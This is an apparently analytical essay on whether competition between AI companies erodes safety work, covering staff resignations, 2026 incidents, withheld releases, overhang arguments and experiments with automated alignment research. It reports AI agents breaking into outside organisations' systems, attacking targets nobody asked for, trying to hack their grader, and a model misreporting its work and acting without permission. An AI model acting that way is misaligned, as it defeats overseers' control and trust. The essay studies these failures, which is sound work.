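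Some tests can't fit into such gaps. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models would help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company couldn't make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that it was high.

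Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway, so in this case fast progress didn't lead it to release a model with weaker safeguards. But it lost the evidence it had hoped to use to persuade other companies and governments to act. This damage to safety research from speed is well documented, and it would happen even if every company followed its safety policy perfectly.

Outside evaluators can get much more time than a launch schedule allows. METR, for example, had 11 weeks at Anthropic. But it was studying how fast the company's research was moving, not deciding whether a model was ready for release, and giving evaluators time is much harder for a company when it delays a launch.

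### What people who left have alleged

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years of working on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon thought staff at OpenAI hadn't grasped how much was at stake. He thought staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

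Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about the future, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

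Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so it's hard to explain his warning as self-interest, although he still had a stake in OpenAI. The main limit of his evidence is that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, which makes him a good witness to why his colleagues kept going but a weaker one on how the company's safety procedures had changed over the years. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic around the same time, said AI companies were "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard.

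Two Anthropic employees who stayed backed parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that the company was trying its best but did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Both had more to lose than Coxon by saying so. Marks's statement is direct evidence that competition affects how people at these companies justify their work, but neither man described a safety check that Anthropic had dropped.

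Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Robinson knew OpenAI's release process far better than Coxon knew Anthropic's. After resigning in the autumn of 2026, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and isn't as careful as it needs to be. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes the essay and OpenAI's answer. The company said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It also said that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

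Robinson put much of the blame on OpenAI's confidence that it can solve problems as they come up. The company releases models, sees what goes wrong and improves its protections, which he said "guarantees periodic failures". He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Competition makes overconfidence harder to correct because extra layers of protection take time to build, though a slower race wouldn't necessarily cure it.

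His complaint also resembles an earlier one by Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, who resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune later reported that Leike's team had never received the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised it. Computing power used for safety experiments can't train the next product, so this shortfall is a more concrete sign of the company's priorities than a general complaint about culture. But the evidence for it is a press report about the company's internal affairs, which is weaker than a published policy.

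### What the summer of 2026 revealed about haste

In the summer of 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents didn't happen because a company had rushed a product past its testers, and many of the known incidents at OpenAI involved models it never meant to release. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had given the models fewer safeguards than its public ones have, to measure the most they could do.

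The evidence of haste is that the companies were slow to notice incidents and slow to tell others about them. Anthropic found three cases by reviewing its past evaluations. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the Australian government and the United Nations were among the organisations that discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into their websites. News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman admitted OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents.

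OpenAI has since built a new system to catch misbehaving agents sooner, and it now requires engineers to use stronger security when they test models. It could probably have taken both precautions earlier. Perhaps its engineers were too busy, or nobody had thought the precautions necessary.

More staff might not have caught the problem either. Greenblatt, who did much of the transcript analysis for an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, had to analyse more than a thousand extremely long records from agents that had run for several days. He had to rely on AI tools, whose summaries were often wrong or overconfident, or left out important details. He concluded that nobody has a good way to oversee large groups of agents. So the problem was caught late partly because of an unsolved research problem. Speed still made this worse, because OpenAI was running hundreds of agents before anyone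 had learned to supervise that many.

### When companies held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The confirmation came a day before its annual developer conference, where it often presents new products and competes with Anthropic for customers. The model could complete harder tasks without help than earlier ones, but it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it gives to users (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026).

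This is strong evidence against the view that companies always release whatever they have built. But the flaws Jain named also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product, because customers don't want an agent that lies about its work. OpenAI was also under unusual public scrutiny after weeks of reports about its agents. A model that users liked but that carried a risk to everyone else would be a harder test of the company's restraint.

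OpenAI had already held back its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, for a similar reason. In August the company said it had temporarily slowed its work on larger models, partly because Astra might reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its framework. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing every step. OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The 2025 framework called for a halt to development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate protections. The delay fits the purpose of that rule, although the company described a slowdown rather than a halt.

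Pauses and faster progress can also happen at the same company. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents. Yet on August 28, Nolan reports, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. In late September it paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions.

Safety policies have also pushed companies to do more. Anthropic says its original policy forced it to develop better filters for dangerous chemistry and biology, because its models needed them to meet the ASL-3 standard. Its 2026 policy weakened the promise to pause but added a risk report every three to six months, explaining why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves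 out important information. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies, its board and a separate group of trustees must approve the report.

The rise in safety workweeks at OpenAI during 2026 is also evidence that racing doesn't always crowd out safety work. But a race can increase safety work and still leave it further behind if AI systems improve faster than the safety teams grow.

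### Did the race cause this?

A company without competitors would still have reasons to hurry. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites an estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, and investors will want that money back. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. But a monopolist could delay a release by three months and keep its customers, while OpenAI would risk losing them to Anthropic. Competition probably raises the cost of delay more than it increases companies' desire for money.

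Competition is also a convenient excuse, because a company that wants to drop a burdensome promise looks better if it says its rivals left it no choice. For Anthropic's pause promise, the competition explanation is at least plausible, because the company followed the policy while the requirements were manageable and dropped it before they became much more demanding. Its critics could answer that a company that never intended to meet the harder requirements would have done the same.

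Companies may be rushing because they think the race is closer than it is. Greenblatt says he heard from a credible source that when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, its staff believed other leading companies had worked out similar methods, when those companies were well behind. According to this source, OpenAI had kept the improvements to itself for some time, and releasing them sped up its competitors much more than it expected. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves less weight than the published policies, but it fits Coxon's description of paranoia at Anthropic. If both accounts are right, some of the haste comes from poor information, and companies could reduce it by learning more about each other's progress, even if none of them became less competitive.

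Company records could separate the effect of rivals from the general effect of faster technology. For each launch, they would need to show when testers first received the finished model, which tests they wanted to run, which they left out and when a competitor's next release was due. If testing was shortest before launches close in time to a rival's, competition would be the likely cause. If it shrank equally before every launch, better automation or a general habit of hurrying would be a better explanation. The tests that staff asked for and didn't get would matter most, because a company can shorten its testing without skipping anything its testers thought necessary.

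## Is safety research more productive when the models are stronger?

A lot of safety research goes better with stronger models, because weak ones can't do what researchers most need to understand. The best argument for moving fast starts from this. Its supporters add that research time close to the arrival of dangerous systems is worth more than research time now, and that going slowly could cause a sudden jump in capabilities later. Someone can accept much of this and still conclude that AI companies should slow down today.

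### What early models couldn't teach

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a well-known version of the argument in 2023, in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. She opposed a moratorium that would have kept researchers from testing their ideas on anything stronger than GPT-4. She wrote that nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first try, so researchers have to see how a model misbehaves, correct it and look again. She argued that a pause would break this loop by limiting researchers to models they could already align pretty well.

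Belrose also pointed out that before GPT-3 came out in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and ran toy experiments. She thought this work did very little good at best, and noted that MIRI, a leader in that period, had admitted that its own work had failed. She expected a pause to bring back such a period, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

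The history doesn't support her as clearly as she suggests. RLHF is the first success on her list, but Christiano's team got its first results with the method three years before GPT-3. It took strong language models to show the method's value, but the method was ready for them because people had started early. The field was also smaller before 2020, so weak models weren't the only thing limiting its progress. Critics added that MIRI's failure may show how hard alignment is. They doubted that training a chatbot to be polite counts as progress, since the model may only have learned to play a nicer character.

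Belrose also trusted experiments because researchers can read and change every number inside an AI model, which nobody can do with a child's brain. Training adjusts those numbers directly, so she thinks it would almost surely weaken a secret plan to harm people, since such a plan doesn't help the model score well. But this depends on the scores rewarding the right things, and training can strengthen a deception that fools the people or programs grading the model.

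In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Belrose that researchers could learn little from early models. He compares alignment work on 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

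The Hugging Face break-in is his main example of what only recent models could have revealed. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the program that graded them. No experiment on a 2023 chatbot could have shown how such a group behaves, or how hard it is for people to supervise one. Tests that tempt agents to blackmail someone would not have worked on a 2023 chatbot either, since the model has to be able to plan and carry out the blackmail. Experiments on deception became possible somewhat earlier, with models at the level of GPT-3, according to *Are short timelines actually bad?*, an essay written before GPT-4 came out.

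The essay also describes research that didn't need powerful models. Interpretability researchers had learned a good deal from models small enough to run on a laptop, some with only two layers. Induction heads, the circuits that continue a pattern, appear even in models that small. The conceptual work Soares wants needs no model at all. According to the essay, the work people can do in advance is usually also the work that needs the most serial time. The early years are therefore a good time for projects that nobody can rush later, though a poor time for experiments on dangerous behaviour.

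None of this shows that researchers need stronger models right now. They also need time with the ones they have, because new models arrive faster than researchers can finish a long study of the old ones. While researchers still have much to learn from current models, another year with them may be worth more than earlier access to the next ones. Amodei himself thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it for alignment.

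Belrose's objection would become strong again if a halt lasted so long that researchers ran out of things to learn. Today's models may also turn out to be the bacteria compared with systems far beyond human level. Her answer is gradual progress, in which researchers use well-tested AI from one generation to help align the next, so she especially worries about anything that would make progress jump.

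### How much more is a late year worth?

Christiano expects that if AI progress speeds up today, slower progress later will make up for about half of the lost time. He reasons that progress also depends on investors raising their budgets, chips improving, people learning the field and companies building products. Impressive AI speeds up all of these, but each still takes time.

He also thinks that most of the safety community's work is at least ten times less valuable than work done close to a catastrophe, though he puts the average gap lower. Governments and the public also do more at that stage. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an attempt by two outsiders to reconstruct OpenAI's reasoning, points out that governments tend to regulate in response to existing systems, and that the public learns to cope with AI partly by using it.

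The formula for safety work, which adds up researchers times productivity for each year, shows what these claims imply. Suppose 100 researchers have four early years, in which each does one unit of work a year, and two late years, in which each does $k$ units. A speed-up takes away one early year and gives back half a late one:

$$W_{\text{normal}} = 100\,(4 + 2k) \qquad W_{\text{faster}} = 100\,(3 + 2.5k)$$

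If $k$ is 2, both come to 800. If it is 10, the faster path produces 2,800 units against 2,400, or a sixth more. The half year and the factor of ten are Christiano's guesses, and the other numbers are invented. Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Value of a late year | Further assumption | Normal pace | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 early years | None | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| 2 early years | None | 800 | 800 |
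| 10 early years | Progress doesn't slow down later | 2,400 | 2,300 |
| 10 early years | The field grows by 28% a year | 6,722 | 6,891 |
| 2 early years | The field grows by 28% a year | 1,826 | 1,692 |
| 10 early years | Only the two late years are left | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The 28% growth rate comes from *Are short timelines actually bad?*. Growth weakens the case for speed because the speed-up removes the last half year, when the field is largest. A late year then has to be worth about 5.5 early ones, instead of two, for the speed-up to be a net benefit. If the growth comes from stronger models attracting researchers, though, speed would bring them in sooner and the penalty would shrink. The essay suggests that GPT-3 may have led funders to support more safety jobs, but that later progress probably had little further effect on hiring.

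Whether faster progress now means slower progress later is just as uncertain. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reached the same ratio as Christiano by a different argument. If better algorithms and better chips contribute about equally to progress, a pause in work on algorithms gains six months now but loses three later. But a researcher who had studied progress in AI and other technologies told Christiano that large advances didn't seem to slow later progress. The researcher called this work very preliminary, and most of the trends in it were still growing exponentially, so it may not apply to a technology that is running out of easy gains.

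Recent history doesn't much support Christiano's argument either. AI companies moved very fast from 2023 on, and METR then found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. Progress might have sped up even more without the earlier rush, and nobody can observe that alternative, but the expected slow period hadn't arrived by November 2026.

The last row of the table matters most today. If the late period has already begun, a speed-up only uses up valuable years, because no low-value early ones are left. Christiano thought in 2023 that faster progress had already become harmful, but he said he would fairly likely change his mind about that year in hindsight, because really good safety work might begin only once there were systems whose dangers people could study. If Amodei is right about the gold mine, such systems now exist, so the fast progress of 2023 looks better than it did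 at the time, and fast progress now looks worse.

The sum also leaves out serial time. Under Christiano's assumptions, the time available falls from six years to five and a half, which is too short for a project that needs six years of sequential work.

### The fear of a sudden jump

Overhang is the main reason to think that slow progress could be dangerous in itself. Suppose governments banned large training runs but let chip companies carry on. Belrose thought this likely, because chips have many other uses and a ban on chip research would be politically much harder. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued, then after a pause of $t$ years a dollar would buy

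$$2^{t/2.5}$$

times as much as before, which comes to four times after five years and 16 times after ten. When the ban ended, developers could train far larger models at once. Capabilities might leap past anything researchers had studied, and they would get less time at each level on the way up. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from such fast takeoffs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Five years of cheaper chips during a pause would therefore allow a jump in computing power about as big as OpenAI made in each of those two years. That would be unwelcome if it happened all at once, but a much larger jump would require companies to stockpile chips or save up better algorithms during the pause.

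Other technologies offer little support for the fear that AI progress would catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports on a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event stopped a technology, its main ingredient kept improving, and progress then caught up. The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it didn't rise much until 1963, largely because the Second World War had diverted industry to other things. Once drivers put jet engines, which had been developed for aircraft in the meantime, in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years but never quite returned to the old trend.

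AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and talented people move to other fields while it lasts. Chipmakers would also have less reason to improve AI chips if their biggest customers stopped growing. These reasons apply best to a long legal ban and are weaker for a pause of a few months, when companies would keep their staff and data centres and everyone would know work would soon resume.

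Belrose had other objections to a pause besides overhang. She expected that other countries would carry on while the West paused, that the least careful researchers would work for whoever still allowed the research, and that arguments over when to resume would turn into a culture war. She also thought that a world government strong enough to enforce a global ban might become a permanent tyranny. Critics replied that few people supported the plan she was attacking, since most wanted a pause to lead to lasting international rules rather than simply expire. She answered that they couldn't assume those rules would follow.

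Belrose's estimate of the danger explains much of the disagreement. She put the existential risk from a technical alignment failure at 1–2%, and the chance of tyranny if a global pause worked at roughly 30–40%. On those estimates, extra time for safety research could never justify a pause. Someone who thinks misalignment is ten times as likely has much more to gain from a pause, but would still have to doubt Belrose's figure for tyranny to support one.

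### Altman's case for starting early

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published by OpenAI in February 2023, Sam Altman wrote that safety and capabilities often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. He also used the fear of overhang, or unused computing power, as an argument for building AGI soon. AGI could come soon or late, and the takeoff after it could be fast or slow. Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest of these four combinations, because companies could coordinate more easily and there would be less overhang (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*).

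*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* concedes that long timelines with a slow takeoff would be even better, but argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. In 2023 the frontier companies were few and all Western, and most acknowledged the risk. They also needed so much computing power that outsiders could see who was building what. Over a longer period, chips could become cheaper and let in many more developers, some less careful and some in countries that are harder to negotiate with.

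One reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because it depends mostly on the technology. A company can only choose to go faster and hope that the takeoff is slow. The reader still favoured going faster and gave some rough odds. If alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff, humanity survives 0% of the time if companies speed up and 1% if they don't. If alignment is merely tricky and overhang matters, it survives 50% of the time if they speed up and 5% if they don't. If both worlds are equally likely, the overall odds of survival are 25% with speeding up and 3% without. Nearly all of that gap comes from the assumption that using up overhang would raise survival from 5% to 50%, and the reader offered no evidence for such a large effect.

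Altman's hope for coordination has fared poorly so far. One LessWrong reader thought that ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and made coordination harder, and the responses of Google, Meta and Chinese investors support that view. Still, there are few enough leading companies that Altman could match Amodei's offer on outside evaluators within days.

A year after Altman's statement, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Even 1% of that sum would nearly have doubled the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that by his own reasoning, abundant chips make takeoff faster and more dangerous.

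Altman's defenders could reply that overhang means unused computing power, so chips that developers use immediately don't add to it. That is true of chips in a steady build-up, but the extra chips would still bring AGI closer without helping anyone learn how to make it safe. That is a bad result for a company that wants safety to progress faster than capabilities.

### What the chip boom did to overhang

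The capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. In August 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*. The rest of the industry has also grown fast, though less quickly. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* finds that the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by 70% a year, to nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025.

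This boom has used up much of one kind of overhang, the money that companies could have spent on AI but hadn't. In 2023 a rich company that suddenly took AI seriously could multiply its spending within a year or two. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that, as of June 2026, the cloud companies' spending was on course to exceed their incoming cash by the end of the year. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI will use up another $40 billion in 2027. With budgets this stretched, companies have less room for a sudden leap in spending, as Altman's argument implied.

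For now, individual companies can still increase their computing power faster than the world's supply grows by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as factories made new chips, and Epoch AI thinks capability progress might then slow.

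The boom has also enlarged another kind of overhang. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If someone discovers a much more efficient way to train or run AI, developers can apply it to all these chips immediately. In the discussion of Altman's statement, a LessWrong reader defined overhang in this sense, as the chance that a new algorithm leads to transformative AI before developers have used all the computing power they could.

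By that definition, the world has far more overhang than it did in 2023, partly because OpenAI moved quickly and ChatGPT set off the boom. So Altman was probably right about money but wrong about chips. The chips matter more if AI systems start to find better algorithms themselves, because a better algorithm could spread through existing data centres in days, while new ones take much longer to build.

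### Slowing down when it counts

Katja Grace of AI Impacts considered all of these arguments before Altman and Belrose published theirs. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) found each one plausible but possibly wrong, and didn't try to settle the matter. Her main complaint was that people willing to attempt something as ambitious as aligning a superintelligence dismissed slowing AI down as too difficult.

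She gave examples of societies holding back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. Concern about safety or ethics has also slowed nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning, often without a treaty. She argued that even one extra year could help, because safety research continues, relations between countries change, and public opinion can shift as quickly as it did in February 2020.

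Grace also questioned whether a careful developer should speed up just because a rival is racing. In one of her models, the rival works only on capabilities, but half of the careful developer's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. An AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom. The careful developer does best by working only on safety, even though it then has no chance of winning, because making the likely winner half safe is worth more than a chance of coming first with an unsafe system. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and this one depends on the rival using the research, but it shows that having a reckless competitor doesn't automatically justify racing.

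One argument on her list concerns a developer that can slow down only a limited amount before rivals overtake it. If research is more productive later, the developer should save its slowdown until then. With Christiano's factor of ten, six months of delay near the end produce as much safety work as five years of delay now, so waiting is better if the developer has more than a 10% chance of actually slowing down later. If late research is only twice as productive, that chance has to be above 50%. These thresholds are based only on the amount of research. The real thresholds are higher, because a developer that fails to slow down may also release something dangerous.

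Altman accepted in 2023 that companies would probably need to coordinate on slowing down "at critical junctures". Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared this to an oil company that keeps drilling but promises to do excellent work on climate change at some unspecified later date. The post warned that even an honest company might keep waiting for conclusive proof of a crisis and never get it.

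The summer of 2026 gave some idea of how a company responds to a warning. OpenAI slowed its work on larger models, but by late August it was training a more powerful one, so the slowdown was probably much shorter than the six months in the example. Any longer slowdown would also have to come when the company was closest to the prize and under the most pressure to continue.

Amodei thinks it is time to slow down, because AI now helps build its successors and the Hugging Face agents showed what a more capable group might do. Someone who would rather slow down later, when models are even better, should be able to name the warning sign they are waiting for and explain why companies would heed it when they have heeded earlier ones only briefly.

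## Can AI speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities?

Amodei worries about AI's growing role in building its successors, but that role also gives many safety researchers hope, since AI that can improve AI might also help make it safe. Under the leading plan, people first check that today's models aren't working against them, then use those models to do the safety research the next generation needs. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a chain in which Agent 0 helps to show that Agent 1 is safe, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the work at each step.

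The plan needs small gaps between generations, so that each model is capable enough to study the next. It also needs AI to speed up safety research about as much as it speeds up capabilities. So far, AI agents have done very well on safety problems with a clear score and badly on open-ended ones, and much of safety research is open-ended.

### How far AI already builds AI

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In its full form, an AI system would design and develop its successor without human help. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that full recursive self-improvement may never happen, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

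Anthropic says that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that staff produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

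Anthropic also tested whether its models could judge what to do next in a research project. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice could have been better. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so the models are useful for a second opinion but shouldn't run the project.

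OpenAI reported in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller one, Luna, meaning that Sol handled the training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers also use Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. The claim about Luna is hard to assess, and Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI left it out of the 81-page safety document released with the models.

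These reports, together with METR's estimate that capability progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, suggest that the feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI is partly in place. AI does most of the coding and runs many of the experiments, while people still choose the problems and decide which results to believe.

### Choosing the right experiment

Researchers often say that AI lacks "research taste", the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the second and third of these. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks and kept the details secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist prompts designed to break its safeguards.

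To separate taste from coding skill, they didn't let the model being tested write any experiment code. It describes an experiment, a fixed agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 builds and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits, and took the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The main measure is

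$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip time the expert needed}}{\text{chip time the model needed}}$$

for reaching the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. The quality of the final solutions, regardless of chip time, doubled every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The speed at which models reach good solutions has therefore improved much faster than their ability to find better ones.

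Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system compare 540 of the models' submissions with the existing literature, and it found no new components. The human experts' submissions didn't contain any either. Prime Intellect also saw no fundamentally new method when it set agents to work on a different problem with a clear score, so the pattern isn't limited to these eight tasks.

A more worrying weakness was that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was real. The strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. In safety research, failing to repeat experiments could lead someone to trust a fix that had worked by luck.

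Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much less guidance. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, both close to safety research, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models take on and how well people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as if for a top AI conference.

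The researchers gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help, but their judgment was poor. They tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

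AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than redesigning the study. A second system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models might also do better. Still, the contrast with *TasteVal* is large, and one likely reason is that the models there saw a score after every experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. No human expert tried the tasks without a score, so people might have slowed down just as much.

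### Agents that did alignment research

Anthropic has tested automated alignment research directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

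$$\frac{\text{strong model's result} - \text{weak teacher's result}}{\text{result with correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's result}}$$

A score of 0 means the strong model only matches its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

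The agents developed their methods on chat data, and the gain held up only partly on other problems. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. Their second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that one of the top methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point in Anthropic's real training system, which was within the noise. This was a weak test, because they tried only one method with a simple way of scoring. But the agents could also submit as many answers as they liked to the main test, which makes their score of 0.97 look better than it would with only one attempt.

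In August, Anthropic reported a broader experiment with ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed ways to train a small model and tried them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests but not the test questions. A method didn't count if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

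The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, with the lowest share for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking (gaming a goal instead of meeting it). All ten also improved results on a safety test the agents had never seen and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the human ideas closed 20%. The best human idea came within about 20% of the agents' best. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried more than 150 methods for deception alone. On average, the agents needed six hours of trial and error to overtake the best human ideas, so much of their advantage probably came from being allowed to keep trying. This was affordable because the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared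 with $150 for a human researcher.

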